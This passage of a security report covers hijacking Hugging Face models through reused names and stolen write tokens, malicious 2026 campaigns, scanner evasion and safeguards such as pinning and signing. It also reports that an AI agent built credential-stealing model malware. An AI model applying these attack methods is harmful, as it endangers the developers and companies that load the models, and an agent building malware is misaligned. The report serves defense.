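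Unit 42 did not establish how many names an attacker would have to register to reach thousands of projects. In the study, one sentiment classifier appeared in 449 repositories, while most of the flagged models can have appeared in only a few. If abandoned names follow the same pattern, an attacker could reach hundreds of projects by registering one well-chosen name, but Hugging Face would have to block thousands of names to protect every project.

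Some developers may mistake a version number in a repository's name for a fixed version. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that many publishers put each new version in a separate repository instead of adding commits to the old one. If OldMillLab published "claim-sorter-v2" this way, the "v2" would only be part of the name, and anyone with write access could still change the files in the repository.

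### Malicious models found in 2026

No public report appears to describe a malicious takeover of a model's name on Hugging Face, through either namespace reuse or a stolen token. The documented takeovers are researchers' demonstrations. The criminals whose malicious models came to light in 2026 published them from their own accounts.

The largest of these campaigns began in September. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories in seven accounts, posing as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. They relied on users who had turned on "trust_remote_code". The most popular one had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's scanners missed it because they looked for known malware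 and dangerous file formats, and the script was ordinary Python code.

Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories. New accounts are free and easy to replace, and imitation was already bringing in money, which may help explain why nobody has caught a criminal using an abandoned name.

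In November, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported on a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. Two of them, from a single account, had a Windows program for controlling the victim's machine attached to the end of the file, a part that the software running the model never reads. The account's owner later changed the models' chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt, so that the models' replies included instructions to run a command that unpacked the program.

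The "2400+ victims" in the title are downloads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), those two models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and their owner added the command on November 26, the day before Düzgün published the count. Most people who downloaded them therefore had the hidden program but not the instruction that would start it.

The account had the same owner throughout, so this was not a takeover. But the attacker used the weakness that takeovers depend on by changing the files behind an unchanged name. Only people who fetched the later version got the working attack.

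Some fake models also steal the credentials needed for a takeover. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, built by an AI agent, whose files collected credentials from machines that loaded it. The agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys. JFrog, the software company that discovered the campaign, found no sign of a real victim, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. A more effective version could collect write tokens from people who publish models.

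### Who would notice a takeover

The absence of reported takeovers is weak evidence that none has happened, because few people are in a position to notice one.

If a stranger reuses an abandoned name, the former owner has left and probably isn't watching, and the users' programs keep working. Harrow Mutual's server would save the stranger's files in a folder named after the new commit, so the evidence would be on its disk, but nobody would have a reason to look there until the claims decisions went visibly wrong. If the attacker uses a stolen token, the owner can find the commit in the repository's history, but in a lab where six people upload files, each may assume a colleague made it.

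Outside researchers can scan a repository's current contents, but they usually need an earlier copy to recognize a replacement. A scanner is unlikely to detect altered weights, but new Python files should be easier to spot. In the 2024 versioning study, only 1.58% of 52,227 model repositories had any changes to their code files, so a tool that reported every such change would raise few false alarms.

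Hugging Face is in the best position to check, because it presumably knows when each account was created. It could list the names that have passed to new owners and look at what those owners published, but it doesn't seem to have released such a list. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against conspicuous attacks than against quiet ones. As an invented example, suppose that a takeover that installs a miner has an 80% chance of becoming public, and one that quietly alters a model's weights has a 5% chance. The chance of hearing about neither of two miner attacks would be 4%, while the chance of hearing about none of ten weight alterations would be 60%. Security companies did find the noisy campaigns of 2026, and they would probably also have found a miner in a popular model. There is much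 less reason to think they would have found altered weights in an obscure one.

### Takeovers of software packages

Criminals have already taken over ordinary software packages in similar ways. The phpass hijack of 2022 used an old GitHub name. According to MITRE, the ctx hijack used an expired email domain. Whoever registers such a domain receives the mail sent to its old addresses, including password-reset messages.

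This is also a kind of name reuse, and it could presumably work on Hugging Face. If OldMillLab's administrator had signed up with an email address at the lab's domain and the lab later let the domain expire, a stranger could register the domain and try to reset the account's password. A scan for deleted accounts, like Google's, would miss this because the account would never have been deleted.

Shai-Hulud, a worm, spread through the JavaScript package index npm in 2025 by using stolen tokens. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of that developer's packages, and the people who installed those spread it further.

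A second wave began on November 24, 2025. GitGuardian analyzed data from 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. About 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software automatically. Criminals clearly use stolen publishing tokens when they can collect them in bulk.

The worm was still spreading in October 2026, when a variant got into the npm package tensorlake. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the variant generated valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of where a package came from. A user who checked the origin of an infected package could have found nothing wrong. The variant also deleted the files in the victim's home directory if someone revoked the stolen GitHub tokens, so victims who followed the usual advice to revoke first could lose their data.

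A stolen Hugging Face write token, like a stolen npm token, lets an attacker publish under a trusted name without anyone's approval, and developers keep both kinds on the same machines. But a worm would spread less easily through models. npm can run a package's code as soon as someone installs it, while a model can run code only if the victim loads an unsafe file format or has enabled custom code. Many people who download models also never publish any, so a worm that reached their machines would have no published models to infect.

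Existing users of a hijacked model, however, are often worse protected than users of a hijacked package. Software projects commonly keep a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of each package, so a malicious new version doesn't reach them until someone updates the file. Tools such as npm audit and pip-audit warn developers about packages with known problems. Nguyen and colleagues write that equivalent mechanisms for models are immature or don't exist. Harrow Mutual's job would fetch a malicious commit the next night, and if Hugging Face removed the commit a week later, no tool would alert the insurer that it had been running it.

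Attackers can also reach a model's users without altering the model. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on the software library for YOLO, a family of models that recognize objects in images. The attackers altered the library's files for downloading and loading models so that it ran cryptocurrency-mining malware before loading anything. Pinning the model would not have helped, because the malware was in the library.

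## Which safeguards stop which takeover

Harrow Mutual could lose control of its claims model if a stranger registered OldMillLab's abandoned name or a thief used a write token that one of the lab's researchers leaked. Few safeguards work against both. For example, replacing the token doesn't keep a stranger from registering the name, and blocking reuse of the name doesn't stop someone who has a token. Pinning helps in either case because a pinned program requests particular files, no matter who controls the repository.

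### Pinning the nightly job

Suppose the insurer's programmer had set the "revision" parameter in the loading line to the full identifier of the commit they tested two years ago. The lab later transfers its models to the institute and deletes its account, and a stranger registers the lab's old name and uploads a malicious claim-sorter. The job requests the tested commit from the stranger's repository. That repository's history doesn't include the commit, so the loading call stops with an error.

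To make the page look genuine, a stranger might copy the lab's whole commit history into the new repository and add a malicious commit at the end. The pinned job would then run, but with the lab's original files.

The pin also prevents a thief with a stolen write token from changing what the job runs. The thief can add commits to claim-sorter, but the job ignores them. The thief can also delete the repository, which would keep any new server from downloading the model. The insurer's existing server could probably keep running, since it already has a copy of the pinned commit and a full identifier always refers to the same files.

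The interruption is itself a risk because, with 3,000 claims waiting, the quickest way to repair the failed job is to delete the revision from the loading line. The job will then load the stranger's latest commit and appear to work again. The pin protects the insurer only if someone finds out why the commit disappeared before removing the pin.

### Gaps in a pin

Only a full commit identifier gives this protection, because whoever controls a repository also controls its branches and tags. A shortened identifier may also be risky, because an attacker might be able to create a tag with the same name. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from a release before version 1.0, recognizes a revision as a commit identifier only if it has exactly 40 characters.

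Each loading call needs its own pin to a specific commit. Programs that use language models usually load the model in one call and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process, in another. If the programmer pins only the model, the tokenizer still comes from the latest commit. With custom code turned on, the tokenizer call can also load new Python files from that commit.

Custom code can also be in a different repository from the weights. Transformers then fetches the Python files from the repository named in the model's configuration file. Suppose claim-sorter's configuration points to OldMillLab/shared-code. Pinning claim-sorter keeps its weights and configuration from changing, but the library still takes the newest version of the shared code unless the programmer also sets a separate parameter, "code_revision". The pinned configuration will also keep pointing to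 shared-code after the lab has left the hub. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises users to turn on custom code only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read, which here would mean reading both repositories.

Pinning a commit fixes which files are loaded but doesn't check whether they are safe, so it protects only people who chose their version before the takeover. If another insurer discovers claim-sorter a week after the takeover, tests it and pins the latest commit, its job will load the attacker's files every night.

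Pinned users also stop receiving corrections. If the lab discovers that claim-sorter rejects valid claims and publishes a better version, Harrow Mutual will keep rejecting valid claims until someone changes the pin. Each change of pin could select a malicious commit, but this risk arises far less often than with a nightly update. If a thief's commit stays up for one week in a year, an unpinned nightly job is certain to load it. A programmer who moves the pin to the latest commit on four random days a year has about an 8% chance of selecting it, and can also compare the two versions before switching.

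### Whether the library checks the files

A commit identifier depends on the hashes of the files, so a program could in principle verify that it received the right files. But in the same older release of Hugging Face's library, an ordinary download only compares the file's size with the size the hub reported. This check catches downloads cut short by a broken connection, but not altered weights, which can be exactly the same size as the originals.

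A pin therefore relies on the hub to deliver the files that belong to the commit. That is reasonable against the takeovers described here, since neither someone who re-registers an old name nor someone who steals a token controls the hub's storage. A pin wouldn't protect against an intruder who controlled that storage.

Since late 2025, users have been able to run a separate check with a command written by the contributor hanouticelina (2025), which compares the hashes of local files with the hub's. According to Hugging Face, the command only warns about extra files by default, so a malicious script added to the folder wouldn't make the check fail.

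The command can detect damage or tampering on the insurer's own disk, but not a takeover, because the expected hashes come from the hub. If Harrow Mutual had downloaded the stranger's files and checked them against the stranger's repository, every hash would have matched.

### Private copies

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that companies scan and verify models for sensitive or production use, then copy them into storage the companies control. Harrow Mutual's job would then load claim-sorter from a folder on the company's network, and nothing that later happened to OldMillLab's name or tokens would affect it. The job would also keep working if the lab deleted the model.

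Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that an unpinned job still fetches newer versions, so the files that Hugging Face's library saves automatically don't serve this purpose.

A private copy made after the takeover is no better than a pin. Any private copy also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who can write to the company's storage can change the model. A copied configuration file can still point to code on the hub, so the company has to copy that code too or block the library from going online.

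Software can also apply weaker checks to local files than to files from the hub. Transformers lets a model's author supply custom code for generating text. The library required `trust_remote_code` before running such code from the hub, but ran it from a local folder without that option. Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* closed this gap in June 2026. Until then, a company that used this feature with a local copy of a model could have run the author's code while believing that custom code was turned off.

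### Searching for abandoned names

A company can also look for vulnerable names before anyone exploits them by listing every model its software uses and checking whether each owner still exists. Saraf and Balassiano advise searching default settings and comments as well as the lines that load models. Legit Security recommends replacing any redirected name with the name it now leads to. If Harrow Mutual had searched its code after the lab moved, it would have found the redirect and could have switched to the institute's name within minutes. The stranger could then have registered OldMillLab without affecting the insurer.

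A simple search, like Google's daily scans, finds nothing wrong once an attacker has registered the name and recreated the model. A search of the company's own code also misses names in third-party libraries and model configuration files. Searching can't detect a takeover through a stolen token, because the repository keeps its name and owner.

### Safe formats and malware scanners

If a malicious version does get through, the victim's settings can still limit the damage. A program that accepts only safetensors and has custom code turned off leaves the attacker little except altered weights. But according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers loads safetensors files when they are available, so the user has to set it to refuse other formats. Harrow Mutual can't use both settings, because claim-sorter needs its custom code.

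Scanners catch some malicious code. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that Hugging Face runs three scanners made for models and two general malware scanners. The paper also describes pickle files that could evade such tools, including Hugging Face's scanners and PyTorch's restricted mode. The most successful type got past the scanners in 63% of tests.

Scanners also miss real malicious uploads. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) ran 145,000 recently uploaded models from three platforms and recorded what each one did on the machine. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One model that opened a reverse shell had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads. PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, detected 56% of the 41, and three other existing scanners detected 29%, 80% and 93%. These percentages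 cover only the models that the study's own program caught, so the scanners' true detection rates could be higher or lower.

Running a model reveals more than reading its files, and it is fast enough for a hub to do with new uploads, since half of the models tested took no more than 12.3 seconds. But the program that runs the models reports only harmful actions on the machine, such as opening an outside connection, so it would miss altered weights.

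### Retiring old names

Hugging Face could protect all users from name reuse by refusing to let strangers register old names. This would have stopped Legit Security from registering "sberbank-ai" and Unit 42 from taking over models in Google's and Microsoft's catalogs. But a contributor to *How to change your username* looked in July 2026 and found no public statement on whether Hugging Face reserves an organization's old name, or for how long.

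Retiring every name would block some legitimate reuse. In 2024 the user MaxwellMeyer wanted to name an organization "PramaLLC", but their personal account already had that name. They had used up their one permitted name change, so Hugging Face's staff renamed the personal account and freed the name for the organization. A strict rule would have prevented the transfer. It would also lock out returning owners, for instance if OldMillLab found new funding and wanted its account again.

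Strict retirement could also make squatting worse. Someone could register a company's name and then delete the account, leaving the name unavailable to everyone, including the company. Some platforms instead hand over unused names. Under GitLab's *Name Squatting Policy*, support staff contact the owner of a requested name and can release it if the owner hasn't replied after about three weeks. That is a fair way to deal with squatters, but programs may still be using the name even if its owner doesn't reply.

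These are strong objections to retiring account names, but they carry little weight if only the names of individual models are retired, as GitHub does with repositories. If Hugging Face retired only OldMillLab/claim-sorter, a local history society could register "OldMillLab" and publish its own models there, while Harrow Mutual's job would get an error. If the lab returned, it could ask staff to unlock the old name.

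Hugging Face would still have to decide which names to retire. GitHub publishes its thresholds, such as 5,000 downloads for a public container image whose owner changes their username. Such a threshold misses less popular names that somebody's software still depends on. Hugging Face could do better by retiring any model name that programs still request after the owner has left, since its own servers receive those requests.

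Another solution is to let names change hands but make software check who owns them. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, does this for projects that publish automatically from GitHub. According to its *Internals and Technical Details*, PyPI checks the repository owner's GitHub ID as well as their name, so a stranger who registers an abandoned GitHub name can't publish the old owner's package.

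A model hub could apply the same idea to downloads. Harrow Mutual's loading line would include the lab's account ID, and the hub would refuse the request if the name now belonged to a different account. Unlike a pinned commit, this check would allow the lab's updates, but it would also allow updates from anyone with a stolen write token, because those also come from the lab's account.

### Limiting and canceling tokens

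Organizations on Hugging Face's paid Team and Enterprise plans can require an administrator to approve members' tokens. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* explains that this policy blocks classic read and write tokens from the organization's resources and allows a member's fine-grained token only after approval. If OldMillLab had used the policy, the junior researcher's all-purpose write token could not have changed claim-sorter.

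However, the default policy accepts every kind of token, and a lab on the free plan can't change it. Administrators' own fine-grained tokens, which may be the most powerful, need no approval. Approving a token also doesn't make it harder to steal or stop a thief from using it.

Personal tokens also last until someone revokes them, so one that leaked in 2023 may still work today. In June, Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) introduced an alternative for CI servers, which build, test and publish software automatically. If OldMillLab uploads new versions of claim-sorter from such a server on GitHub, it no longer has to store a write token there. GitHub can instead give the server a signed proof of its identity, which the server exchanges for a temporary Hugging Face token. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, this token expires after an hour and works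 for only one repository.

This is a substantial improvement, because the Shai-Hulud worm infected many such servers. But a stolen token that lasts an hour still gives an attacker time to upload a malicious model. An attacker who can change the lab's publishing script on GitHub doesn't need to steal a token, because the script will obtain a valid one. PyPI's *security model* warns of this weakness in PyPI's similar system. The change doesn't help researchers who upload by hand from their laptops.

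Hugging Face also added service accounts for Enterprise organizations in June 2026. These accounts belong to the organization instead of a person and accept only fine-grained tokens. A researcher's leaked personal write token could also give an attacker access to the repositories of the researcher's other employer, but a token leaked from OldMillLab's service account would not.

If a token leaks anyway, anyone who finds it can now cancel it without logging in, according to Hugging Face. The token stops working everywhere at once, and its owner gets an email. The hub gives the same response whether or not the token exists, so attackers can't use the service to test strings they have collected. With this tool, Lasso could itself have canceled the tokens it found in 2023 instead of waiting for the owners or Hugging Face to act. Companies that search for leaks can automate the cancellation, and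 GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* lists a revocation tool for these tokens.

On the Enterprise plan, an organization's administrators can revoke a member's token from the organization's settings, but this only ends the token's access to that organization. If OldMillLab's administrator revoked a leaked token this way, the thief could still change the researcher's models at the university. Even revoking the token everywhere doesn't undo what the thief has already uploaded.

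### Signed models

A hash can show that a model's files haven't changed, but a signature can also show who approved them. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released OpenSSF Model Signing, a set of tools for signing models. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the list and checks the signature. Publishers who don't want to manage a key can sign with a temporary certificate tied to an email address or an automated publishing job.

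Signing could let Harrow Mutual stay safe without giving up updates. Its job could accept any new version of claim-sorter that the lab had signed and reject everything else.

Checking the model's signature protects Harrow Mutual only if it recorded the lab's real key or identity before the takeover. The stranger who registered OldMillLab can sign the malicious model with a new key, and that signature will be valid. A new user who copies the key from the model's page is no safer, because the stranger now controls that page. An email address used as the lab's identity can also change hands if the lab lets its domain expire.

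The lab also has to keep the signing key apart from its upload token. If one server holds both, a thief who breaks into it can sign malicious files and upload them. The Shai-Hulud variant in the tensorlake package similarly produced valid records of origin for infected software. If the lab keeps the key on a separate device, a thief with only the token can replace the model but can't sign the replacement, so Harrow Mutual's check will reject it. The thief could still restore an old version with a known fault, because the lab's signature on it remains valid. A signature also wouldn't show that someone had poisoned the lab's training data.

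### The safeguards compared

The table applies to people who load a model from their own code. Other victims have fewer options. A website that embeds a hosted app cannot pin a commit, and a customer who deploys a model from a cloud catalog may depend on the provider to check the owner or keep a copy.

| Safeguard | Against a reused name | Against a stolen write token | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
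| Pin to a full commit | Loading fails, or delivers the original files | Ignores the thief's commits | Versions chosen after the takeover; code in other repositories; missed updates |
| Pin to a branch or tag | No protection | No protection | The attacker can create or move both |
| Private copy | Blocks later changes | Blocks later changes | A malicious first copy; access to the company's storage |
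| Search for abandoned names | Works until a stranger registers the name | No protection | Names in other people's software |
| Safetensors only, custom code off | Blocks most malicious code | Blocks most malicious code | Altered weights |
| Malware scanners | Catch some malicious code | Catch some malicious code | New evasion methods; altered weights |
| Name retirement | Blocks the takeover of retired names | No protection | Names below the threshold |
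| Fine-grained tokens and approval | No protection | Limit what the thief can change | Approved tokens can leak |
| One-hour publishing tokens | No protection | Limit the thief's time and reach | A hijacked publishing script |
| Token revocation | No protection | Ends the thief's access | Files already uploaded |
| Signature from a known signer | Exposes the stranger's files | Exposes the thief's files if the signing key is separate | Old signed versions; poisoned training data |
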